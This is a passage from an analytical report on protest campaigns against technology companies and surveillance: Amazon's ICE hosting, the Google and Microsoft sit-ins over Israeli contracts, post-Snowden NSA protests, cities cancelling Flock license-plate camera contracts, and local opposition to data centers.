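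Hosting is also harder to campaign against. Anyone could test Rekognition for $12.33 and show a politician the result, but outsiders have to learn about ICE's servers from contract records and old slides. Amazon sells ICE much the same storage and computing that it sells to retailers and hospitals. To refuse ICE, it would have to judge a customer by its conduct, and activists would then ask it to judge others. If Amazon did refuse, ICE would have alternatives, because Homeland Security plans to add Oracle, Google and Microsoft to the same cloud program, though moving a system like ICM would take time and money.

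The two campaigns differed in more than tactics, so their outcomes don't show that letters work and sit-ins don't. The opponents of Rekognition mostly used petitions and publicity, but they won only when millions of people were protesting over something else. The people who occupied Amazon's premises wanted a concession that would have cost the company more, and no comparable crisis helped them. In 2026 the killings in Minneapolis did bring immigration enforcement to national attention, but Amazon still kept the work, which suggests that the cost of the concession mattered more than the timing.

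A smaller demand might be more likely to succeed. The workers' petition of November 2026 also asks Amazon to investigate whether ICE, Israel and other customers are using Rekognition in ways that violate AWS's own policies. An investigation would cost Amazon far less than canceling a contract, but it could produce evidence that made the contract harder to defend. That gives Amazon a reason to refuse, and it can easily do so by citing its position that it can't see what customers do on its cloud.

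## The sit-ins over Israeli contracts at Google and Microsoft

Employees of Google and Microsoft have occupied company offices to demand an end to work for Israel. Google, which shares a $1.2 billion Israeli cloud contract with Amazon, fired about 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024 and kept the contract. Microsoft also fired protesters, but in September 2025, a month after a sit-in at its president's office, it became the first American technology company to cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit during the war in Gaza. The organizers say their protests forced the decision, while The Guardian credits its own investigation of the unit.

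### Three years of petitions and a ten-hour sit-in

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. A campaign called No Tech for Apartheid began organizing against it the same year. Three participants recall trying petitions, town halls, meetings with managers and internal message boards in *Google Fired Us for Protesting Its Complicity in the War on Gaza* (Khatami, Montes and Sim, 2024). Many employees still knew nothing about the contract. Zelda Montes, a software engineer at YouTube since 2022, first heard of it about six months before the sit-ins, according to *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (Kerr, 2024).

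Google said Nimbus served government ministries and was not aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Days before the sit-ins, Time magazine obtained an internal document showing that Israel's Ministry of Defense had contracted with Google as recently as March 2024. The contract made it hard to describe Google's Israeli business as purely civilian, but the document did not establish how the ministry was using the services.

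On April 16, 2024, more than 100 people protested at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. In New York they hung a 15-foot banner down a staircase, sat on the floor and played Uno. Security guards threatened them with arrest, but the police took about eight hours to arrive, by which time most staff had gone home. The Sunnyvale group occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. The New York and Sunnyvale sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours, according to *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024). Police arrested nine people for trespassing.

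The protesters wanted Google to cancel Nimbus and stop all business with the Israeli government and military. They also made three demands about conditions inside Google, including an end to the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and to retaliation against employees who spoke out. Google fired 28 people the next day and, by the workers' count, about 20 more the following week. Google said that protesters had physically impeded their colleagues' work and that everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption. The workers denied blocking anyone and said some of those fired were bystanders.

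About 50 workers tried to get their jobs back by taking their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, Claims Journal reported. American law protects employees who act together over working conditions, so the case depends largely on whether a customer's use of their work counts as a working condition. John Logan, a professor of labor at San Francisco State University, told Alba and Love that tech workers could argue it does. Even if the board agreed, an occupation would be harder to defend than a petition. No reported ruling or settlement has given the workers their jobs back. An earlier dispute over Google's firing of the activist Laurence Berland ended in a private settlement on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2021).

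The sit-ins did Google little harm. They disrupted parts of two offices for a day, and the 50 people it fired were a tiny share of its workforce of about 180,000. But Nimbus also brought in little money by Google's standards. The entire contract, including Amazon's part, equaled about a day and a half of revenue for Alphabet, which took in $307 billion in 2023. If revenue had been the only consideration, Google could have dropped Nimbus almost as easily as it dropped Project Maven in 2018.

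### A contract designed to withstand protest

Google had also agreed to terms that made Nimbus unusually difficult to leave. In October 2025, The Guardian and two outlets that cover Israel and the Palestinians, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on the contract using leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents. Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, according to The Wire's version of the investigation. Israeli officials had asked for this partly because they feared the companies might give in to employees or shareholders, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That fear was reasonable, because Google's staff had forced it out of Maven three years before it signed Nimbus.

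Before the protests began, the officials had in effect made it harder for Google to give in. Google could still break the contract, but it would risk being sued by a government and losing the trust of other governments that buy its cloud services. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that under the contract's terms, Google and Amazon could not suspend Israel's access as Microsoft had done. Even cutting off a single military unit to calm staff would have breached the contract.

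Both companies denied evading any legal obligations. The EFF, a digital rights group, has written to them repeatedly about their human rights commitments and received no substantive answer. The Nimbus contract remains in force in 2026, and the Israeli military has been moving more of its computing to Google and Amazon.

### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft did not win a share of Nimbus, but Israeli military units kept buying its Azure cloud services. It sold these under what it called a standard commercial relationship, so its usual terms of service applied. In 2024, employees founded No Azure for Apartheid to end these sales, according to The National (2026). Its members also wanted Microsoft to call for an end to what they described as genocide in Gaza, pay reparations to Palestinians and stop discriminating against workers.

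Microsoft fired one of the organizers, the software engineer Hossam Nasr, in October 2024 after he held a vigil outside its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Protesters then interrupted the company's 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025. In May, the engineer Joe Lopez shouted at the chief executive, Satya Nadella, during the opening speech of the company's annual developer conference. Microsoft fired Lopez and two other employees who had interrupted executives.

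A few days before that conference, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The announcement came three months after an Associated Press investigation by Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) and was the first time Microsoft had publicly acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

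The finding rested on incomplete evidence. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents, but Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what the Israeli ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

The campaign probably helped prompt this review. Microsoft said it had acted on concerns from employees and the public, and Anna Hattle, one of the organizers, recalled that the company published its statement the same afternoon the campaign sent executives its petition. Her account appears in *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (Alvarez, 2025), a sympathetic article by a journalist who had covered the protests in person. But the review did not lead Microsoft to restrict any of Israel's services.

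### The stored phone calls

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. By July 2025, the Israeli military was keeping 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

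Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find excuses for arresting people in the West Bank. Several insisted the system had also saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to surveil civilians, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data.

Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited all customers from using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians, so the investigation's findings, if true, meant that a customer had broken them. For more than a year, the campaign had been asking Microsoft to judge Israel's conduct in the war. Now the company could act by enforcing its terms, without judging the war or giving other governments much reason to fear that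 it would drop them over politics.

### The encampment and the president's office

On August 19, current and former employees and local supporters set up a protest camp on a plaza at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. They returned the next day, and police arrested around 20 of them, according to Common Dreams (2025). On August 26, seven current and former employees locked themselves in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, until police arrested them. At a press conference in the same office hours later, Smith criticized the occupation but promised to make sure that customers everywhere respected Microsoft's terms. Protesters also paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

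Microsoft fired Hattle and other participants, bringing the number of people fired during the campaign to at least six. Common Dreams cited a Bloomberg report that the company had asked the FBI for intelligence on the protesters and deleted internal emails containing words such as "Gaza".

The camp and the sit-in took up little of Microsoft's working time. A refusal to work could have disrupted the company more, and over 200 employees had pledged not to handle support requests from the Israeli military. The organizers did not say how many requests employees had refused. Their internal petition had more than 2,100 signatures, or just under 1 percent of Microsoft's workforce of about 228,000.

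### What Microsoft withdrew and what it kept

On September 25, 2025, Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. The reviewers did not look at the stored files, out of respect for customer privacy, and relied instead on Microsoft's own business records. Those records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

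Most of the business continued. Microsoft still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation, and helped protect Israel from cyberattacks. The organizers said the military kept more than 600 subscriptions. In Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel's Access to Cloud Services* (2025), Nasr called the decision a significant but partial win and pointed out that Microsoft still sold technology to air, naval and ground units. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the decision an important first step and asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities.

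Unit 8200 had probably removed the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. Sources told The Guardian that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation, and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to The Guardian's questions. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's withdrawal did little to hinder the surveillance, apart from the trouble of moving the data and perhaps the loss of some AI tools. It did end Microsoft's role in storing the calls, which was one of its employees' goals.

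The early move also reduced what the concession cost Microsoft. In 2023 the company had expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $500 million over that period would have equaled only about three hours of Microsoft's revenue each year, and by September the company was likely to lose much of that money whatever it decided. The bigger risk was to the rest of its business with the ministry, which could now doubt that Microsoft was a dependable supplier.

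### Protest or journalism?

Nasr told Democracy Now! that there was "no doubt" the organizing had caused both reviews and the withdrawal. The Guardian wrote that the decision "results directly" from its investigation, in a report the Irish Examiner ran as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Both were claiming credit for their own work. Smith thanked The Guardian and not the protesters, but he was unlikely to have wanted to reward people who had just occupied his office.

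| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 15 | Microsoft reports no evidence of harm |
| August 6 | Journalists reveal the stored calls |
| August 15 | Microsoft opens its second review |
| August 19–20 | Protesters camp at headquarters |
| August 26 | Protesters occupy Smith's office |
| September 25 | Microsoft announces the withdrawal |

Microsoft opened the second review before the encampment and the sit-in, so neither can have caused it directly. Nasr says the company was trying to prevent protests it knew were coming. That is plausible, since the campaign had already disrupted two of Microsoft's biggest events that year. But the company would have had good reason to investigate such a serious allegation even if its employees had not protested.

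Comparing the two reviews also suggests that the journalists had more influence than the protesters. Employees were protesting before both reviews, but only the second led to any restriction, and the main thing new in August was detailed evidence of a breach. Microsoft said that the article had raised "additional and precise allegations". Press coverage alone had not been enough either. Earlier in 2025, the Associated Press and The Guardian's team had each reported on the Israeli military's heavy use of Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had restricted nothing. Those reports contained less clear evidence that a customer was breaking Microsoft's rules.

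Legal risk may have mattered as much as either. The recordings were stored in the European Union, which has strict privacy laws, and an Israeli Justice Ministry opinion had warned in 2022 that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later filed a complaint against Microsoft with Ireland's data protection regulator, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Diplomatic pressure was also growing. A United Nations commission had recently concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The analyst Rob Enderle, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025), thought companies supporting the Israeli military risked sanctions and boycotts.

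Microsoft might well have acted without the sit-in, though probably not without the investigation. The wider campaign probably had more influence than the sit-in. After two years of staff complaints and a first review that had missed the problem, executives could expect an angry response if a second review also found no evidence. Sixty investors had also demanded better oversight in July, though their $80 million in shares was a tiny fraction of a company worth more than $3 trillion.

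Internal records could settle much of this. Messages from August 6 to 15 would show whether executives worried more about protests, regulators or the facts in the article. The date Covington reported its evidence would be even more useful. The August protests probably made little difference if Microsoft cut off the unit within days of learning about the breach, but the organizers would have a much stronger claim to have influenced the decision if executives had known for weeks and acted only after the sit-in. It would also help to know how Microsoft treated other customers that journalists caught breaking the same rule at times when no employees were protesting.

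Some of The Guardian's sources worked at Microsoft, and the protests may have persuaded one or more of them to talk. If so, the investigation was partly a result of the organizing. None of these records would show that, and outsiders may never find out because the reporters have to protect their sources.

### Later events at Microsoft

Microsoft has not announced a return of the services. It closed the inquiry in 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the September findings unchanged and set out five follow-up steps, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse of its technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) pointed out that the inquiry could not establish what the military had used the stored data for, because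 nobody had examined it. On December 7, 2026, a coalition of legal groups was still asking Microsoft to publish the full findings it had promised, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that his departure followed an internal investigation into whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Microsoft said only that Haimovich was stepping down. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its own actions.

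Globes also reported that Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. The ministry and Microsoft were expected to renew their contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simple products such as desktop software. Microsoft's role may therefore shrink much further than its September decision required. But the work is going to two companies that have promised not to cut Israel off. If journalists found the same kind of surveillance on Amazon's servers, Amazon could not respond as Microsoft did without breaking its contract.

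A year after the encampment, Nasr told KIRO 7 that the withdrawal proved that "direct action works", though the campaign still wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military. Other opponents have turned to regulators. In December 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, their evidence came from a Microsoft whistleblower whose records linked the app to the company's Dutch servers. The groups want the authority to take enforcement action, which could force Microsoft to make changes that its employees can only request.

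## Protests against surveillance, from the NSA to street cameras

It is hard to tell whether protesters or journalists persuaded Microsoft to cut off Unit 8200, or how much the 2013 and 2014 protests against the US National Security Agency (NSA) achieved beyond the leak that prompted them. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had released documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk and obtained emails and other data from companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple. The leak probably did more than the protests to change the law and the companies' behavior. People who have campaigned since 2025 against license plate cameras on their own streets have a better claim to success, because about 280 local governments have ended their contracts for the cameras.

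### After Snowden

On October 26, 2013, protesters marched from Union Station in Washington to the Capitol. HuffPost (2013) put the crowd in the thousands, while TheBlaze's *Hundreds Protest NSA & Mass Surveillance in Nation's Capital* (2013) put it in the hundreds. Free Press, one of the organizers, counted more than 3,000 people and called the march the largest protest against surveillance in American history (*We Rallied to Stop the Spying*, 2013). The coalition behind the march also delivered a petition with over 570,000 signatures. The coalition wanted Congress to investigate the NSA, ban blanket surveillance of phone and internet use, and hold officials who had misled the public accountable. Neither the march nor the petition was direct action, since both asked an authority to act.

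The next big protest took place online on February 11, 2014, when more than 6,000 websites joined The Day We Fight Back, many by showing visitors a banner urging them to contact Congress. According to the organizers' own figures in *February 11th, 2014 was The Day We Fought Back against mass surveillance* (2014), more than 24 million Americans saw the banner, 185,000 of them (fewer than one in a hundred) sent emails, and 89,000 calls got through. CIO reported that another 7,000 calls failed because lawmakers had turned off their voicemail.

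The 2014 protest was much smaller than the online protest of January 2012 against SOPA and PIPA, two internet piracy bills that Congress then shelved. At least 4 million people sent emails in 2012, according to an organizer's estimate quoted in techyes' *Not many of us actually fought on the day we fight back*. That was more than 20 times as many as in 2014. Mic called the 2014 protest a flop and suggested that technology companies had defeated SOPA because it threatened their business, but would not fight as hard over the NSA.

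The companies were awkward allies for the protesters because the NSA was getting data from them. PBS reported that Apple, Facebook and Google had endorsed the USA Freedom Act, the reform bill the protesters supported. Google was missing from the list of participants shortly before the online protest, but the organizers named it as a participant afterwards in a press release, reposted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line February 11, 2014*.

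The companies did more to protect their own networks. On October 30, 2013, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. Google was already encrypting those links, and Yahoo and Microsoft announced similar plans within weeks. In September 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that even Apple could not unlock them for the police. Google, Microsoft and other companies had also gone to court for permission to disclose how many secret government demands they received. In January 2014, two weeks before the online protest, they won the right to publish rough numbers.

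The march may have encouraged some of this, but the companies had a stronger motive because they could lose foreign customers, who had little protection from the NSA under American law.

The USA Freedom Act took longer. In November 2014, nine months after the online protest, its supporters in the Senate fell two votes short of bringing it to a final vote. Congress passed it in June 2015, after a federal appeals court had ruled the NSA's collection of phone records illegal and as the provision the agency relied on was expiring. The act ended bulk collection of those records, though the NSA could still get specific ones from phone companies with a court's approval. The NSA gave up this narrower program in 2019. One organizer had told PBS that the protesters' ultimate goal was "to end surveillance programs in general", but the act did not end the program that obtained data from Google and other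 internet companies.

Snowden's documents affected the courts and the companies without help from protesters. The ACLU, for example, could challenge the phone program because a leaked order showed that Verizon was handing over its customers' records, and the ACLU was a customer. The protests probably helped keep Congress's attention on the issue, but there is little sign that they decided the outcome.

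### City bans on face recognition

Opponents of surveillance had more success with city governments. In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans that summer. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Minneapolis in 2021. Civil liberties groups won these votes mainly through lobbying and public hearings.

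San Francisco's ban on facial recognition changed very little, because its police said they had stopped testing the software in 2017. The city soon amended the ban, but only to let its employees use phones that unlock with the owner's face. Some bans elsewhere did not last once police could argue that they needed the technology to fight rising crime. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia effectively barred local police from using it in 2021, then passed a law a year later allowing it with limits.

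A city ban also can't bind police elsewhere. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other departments to run face recognition searches for them. Sharing between departments later became the main complaint against Flock Safety.

### How Flock became a target

Flock, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells cameras that photograph every passing car and record its license plate, make and color. Police can search these records, usually without a warrant, and can also search those of other departments that share data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Flock operated in more than 6,000 communities and recorded 20 billion plate scans a month.

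*Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026) traces the backlash against Flock to two stories that 404 Media published in 2025. One revealed that local police were searching Flock's camera network on behalf of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The other reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had given herself an abortion.

Activists and journalists found more evidence in public records. According to TechSpot, one records request showed that a Texas department had searched more than 103,000 devices during a single homicide investigation. The town council in Bridgewater, Virginia, canceled its contract after the press revealed that police around the country had searched the small town's data millions of times. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026, The Washington Post had found more than 50 officers accused, charged or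 convicted of misusing plate readers, some to track former partners.

The cameras also help police. Flock says they helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. An early study suggests they deter car theft. But a California police department found in 2024 that Flock had misread the plate in 71 percent of the alerts it sent (Anderson, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*).

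### The contract votes

At least 30 cities canceled Flock contracts between the start of 2025 and early 2026, according to Wilkins. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 90 cities and counties that left Flock in August 2026 alone, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot. In December, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its police contract, with the cameras due to come down by February 1 (Ludy 2026, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*).

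The most useful record is a database from the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras. It lists 284 local governments that ended contracts for license plate readers between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026, nearly all with Flock. A few places appear twice, so the true number is slightly lower. Under 5 percent of the communities where Flock operates had ended their contracts.

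The database gives a short reason for most decisions, and at least 80 entries mention objections from residents or a public backlash. Some campaigns were tiny. Davidson County, North Carolina, canceled after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing, and Wylie, Texas, let its contract lapse after a petition from 700 residents. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, the council approved a contract and unanimously rescinded it the next day. The summaries may overstate the effect of public opposition, because an opponent of the cameras wrote them and officials may prefer to say that they listened to residents than that they wanted to save money. But officials had an obvious reason to listen, because the people complaining could vote them out and the cameras were a small part of what police did.

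Other decisions had less to do with protest. Sheboygan, Wisconsin, dropped Flock after a company representative offered to sell data from the city's 15 police cameras to the city's own public works department. The police chief told the council that losing the cameras would make the city less safe, but that Flock had broken its trust (Zimmermann, 2026, *Sheboygan Common Council Votes to Terminate Flock Safety Contract*). At least 11 governments in the database left after a state acted. On August 28, Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock's cameras, and three days later Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Both states have Republican governors. Several Florida sheriffs ended their contracts after Governor Ron DeSantis criticized the cameras, and many chose to stop using them everywhere, not just on highways, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock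 Safety is having the biggest impact*.

Each departure also made the next one easier. Police value Flock partly because they can search other places' cameras, so the service becomes less useful as those places leave. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave this as a reason for not renewing the city's contract.

A council vote does not always end a city's camera contracts. In August the council in Binghamton, New York, urged the mayor to end the city's contracts with Flock Safety, but only he had the authority to do so, and he defended the cameras (Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026)).

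The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of the news about misuse, as it was with Snowden. But residents everywhere could read the same national stories, and most communities kept their cameras. Researchers could compare towns with active campaigns to similar towns without them, as Biggs and Andrews did for the lunch-counter sit-ins. No other campaign against a technology company offers so many cases to compare. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that the reporting gave residents a reason to object, and their objections led many councils to act.

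### Ring drops its link with Flock

In October 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced a partnership that would have let its customers share video with police through Flock. On February 8, 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in which a network of doorbell cameras finds a lost dog. Many viewers found the idea sinister, and some Ring owners returned their cameras for refunds, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*. Ring and Flock canceled the partnership four days after the advertisement.

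KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026) quotes Ring's statement that the project would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Associated Press' *Amazon scraps partnership with surveillance company after Super Bowl ad backlash* (2026) points out that the advertised dog-finding feature had nothing to do with Flock. Ring may already have had doubts about the project, but given the timing, the backlash very likely at least hastened the decision. Amazon lost almost nothing by canceling the partnership, because it had not started. According to de Boer's *Ring Drops Police Surveillance Partnership*, Ring kept Community Requests, which police use to ask for video, and a partnership with Axon, a Flock competitor.

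The Institute for Justice dates the decision by Flagstaff, Arizona, to cut ties with Flock to December 2025, two months before the advertisement, although *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) described Flagstaff as one of the cities that followed Ring's example. The institute's database has fewer than a dozen contract endings for February and March 2026 combined, so any effect the advertisement had on local governments was small or slow.

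### Destroyed cameras

Some opponents took direct action. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke stood at a busy intersection several times a week, holding up a sign to block a Flock camera's view without damaging the camera. The city's police ended their use of Flock in September 2026, citing residents' privacy concerns. Anderson, reporting for NPR, found local news stories of vandalized Flock cameras in at least 36 states. In Winona, Minnesota, thieves took all eight of the city's license plate readers.

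People who destroy or vandalize Flock cameras risk prosecution. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has warned that they are committing a felony. Police in Virginia charged an Air Force engineer they accuse of destroying or vandalizing 13 cameras over six months in 2025 (Williams, 2026, *Air Force Engineer Charged In Alleged Flock Camera Destruction Spree*). The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported accusations against college students and computer engineers.

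Nobody has published a national count of cameras destroyed, or of cameras removed after contracts ended. Judging by the available numbers, contract votes very probably removed more. El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras with one unanimous vote, about seven times the 21 lost in Winona and the Virginia case together. If the 284 governments in the database averaged 15 cameras each, the number Sheboygan had, ending their contracts would have removed about 4,300. Vandals would have had to destroy almost 120 in each of the 36 states to match that. A destroyed camera can also be replaced while the contract is in force.

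The database lists damage or theft as part of the reason for only three cancellations. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half the county's cameras. King William County, Virginia, canceled after vandalism, and Greenport, New York, cited both vandalism and public debate. Vandalism may have helped opponents elsewhere by attracting news coverage, or hurt them by making them look like criminals, but there is little evidence for either. Langley told people with concerns to take them to their city council, and that approach has probably removed far more Flock cameras than vandalism has.

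### What Flock lost and who gained

Flock made concessions as cities left. In August it cut its default data retention period from 30 days to seven and began requiring officers to enter a case code before searching. The ACLU found the changes largely unsatisfying, according to MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026). Some towns still left, including Barnstable, Massachusetts, which canceled in September because the new safeguards "fell short".

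Flock was still growing when the campaign began to spread. Its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, and investors valued it at more than $8 billion in April. In August, before most of the cancellations, Langley predicted that Flock would gain seven new customers in 2026 for each one it lost. In December, Primack (2026) reported in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* that the company was cutting more than 350 jobs. Voluntary departures in October had already reduced its workforce of about 1,600 by 18 percent, so the departures and layoffs together removed about 41 percent of its staff.

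Flock blamed slower growth for cutting two-fifths of its staff. *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (Overcash, 2026) cites Secure Justice's figure of nearly 300 state and local governments that had left since January, but notes that nobody knows how much of the slowdown political opposition caused. Those governments were only about 5 percent of the communities Flock served, so even if some were large customers, losing them would hardly explain layoffs of that size. The controversy probably hurt Flock more by making new customers harder to win and existing ones more expensive to keep. In Texas, for example, Flock let some customers use their cameras for 90 days without paying after the state froze its funding.

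Some of the business Flock lost went to competitors. Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension of its Flock contract in May 2025 over privacy concerns, and less than a year later the city gave Axon a one-year, $150,000 contract for the same kind of cameras. Langley found Denver's choice odd because Axon also sells equipment to the Department of Homeland Security. Longmont, Colorado, also signed with a competitor. Matthew Guariglia of the EFF told NPR that cities making the switch were "just replacing one color of camera for another". Axon's chief executive told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch, but the company would not say how much business it had gained.

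Denver seems to have been an exception. The Institute for Justice leaves out governments that only switched suppliers, so its 284 entries are mostly places that gave up the cameras, at least for now. Several also made it harder to bring them back. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon cameras when it canceled Flock, El Paso now requires a council vote before the city installs any more, and Bolivar, Missouri, and Sedona, Arizona, banned plate readers. But a driver in one of these places may still pass another government's cameras. Neighboring governments' cameras still record cars inside Asheville, North Carolina, which canceled its contract in August.

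## How local opposition stops data centers in the United States

Stopping a data center is harder for a city than getting rid of license plate cameras, because the city is the cameras' customer and can cancel the contract. A data center developer usually arranges to buy the land privately and asks local officials only for permission to build, and state law limits the officials' right to refuse. Even so, residents have stopped dozens of data centers since 2024, mostly by persuading local officials or voting them out, and very rarely by direct action. But the totals in news reports, such as $130 billion of projects in three months, include many projects that opponents only delayed. One of the best-known refusals, in Saline Township, Michigan, lasted only weeks.

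### What a developer needs

A large AI data center needs hundreds of acres near high-voltage power lines, and developers mostly find such land in the countryside. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital had agreed by May 2025 to buy farmland from three owners, months before the township saw a proposal (Goldman, 2026, *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*). Neighbors can rarely object at this stage because they don't know about the deal. They can protect their own land by signing conservation easements, which restrict what anyone may build there.

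Zoning gives residents their best chance to stop a data center. If the land is zoned for farming, a planning commission considers the developer's request to rezone it, and an elected board then votes. Opponents fill the hearings and collect signatures. A broker at the real estate firm JLL told Fortune (2026) that he had seen opponents canvassing, handing out shirts or putting up yard signs in seven or eight of his recent deals. In Michigan, residents can also seek a referendum on a rezoning. Officials who ignore the opposition may lose their seats. Developers want to build a 2,000-acre complex near the Manassas battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia, and an opponent told Fortune (2025) that the dispute had already led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats.

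Local officials have less say over electricity. The Saline site needs 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear plant, and the state's public service commission approved the utility's contract, according to TV20 Detroit's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene* (2026). Opponents can argue before such a commission that other customers will pay for the new lines and power stations. Consumer advocates in Michigan have made that argument.

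A data center may need both water service from a local supplier and a state permit, but opponents can't count on either to stop a project. In Tucson, Arizona, an activist told Tucson Spotlight that the developer Beale Infrastructure had said its data center, Project Blue, could not proceed without water service. Beale went ahead anyway. *Saline River at center of permit request tied to Oracle* (Braddock, 2026) reported that a permit request involving the river in Saline was still pending in July 2026, when construction was well under way.

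Many developers also ask for a tax break. Officials can make the project less profitable by refusing, but they may already have approved the building.

### One blockade and many hearings

Almost none of this opposition is direct action. One exception was in Tucson on April 24, 2026, when protesters at the Project Blue site stood in front of construction vehicles several times to keep them from leaving. Sheriff's deputies pushed the protesters aside and the trucks drove out, according to AZ Luminaria (2026). As with the San Francisco bus blockades, the delay itself cost the company very little.

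Police have arrested data center opponents elsewhere, but mostly for much milder conduct. The news site Futurism counted at least 37 arrests in 2026, many for breaking petty rules (cited in Tom's Hardware, 2026). In Claremore, Oklahoma, police arrested Darren Blanchard after he spoke a few seconds past his three-minute limit at a city council meeting about another Beale project, and the city charged him with trespassing (404 Media's *Man Opposing Data Center Arrested for Speaking Slightly Too Long*). In Emporia, Kansas, police arrested a physics teacher for clapping (404 Media's *Person Opposing Data Center Arrested for Clapping at City Meeting*). Both had come to take part in a public meeting, so neither was practicing civil disobedience in the usual sense. In the Netherlands, by contrast, police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data center in November 2026 (Tom's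 Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*).

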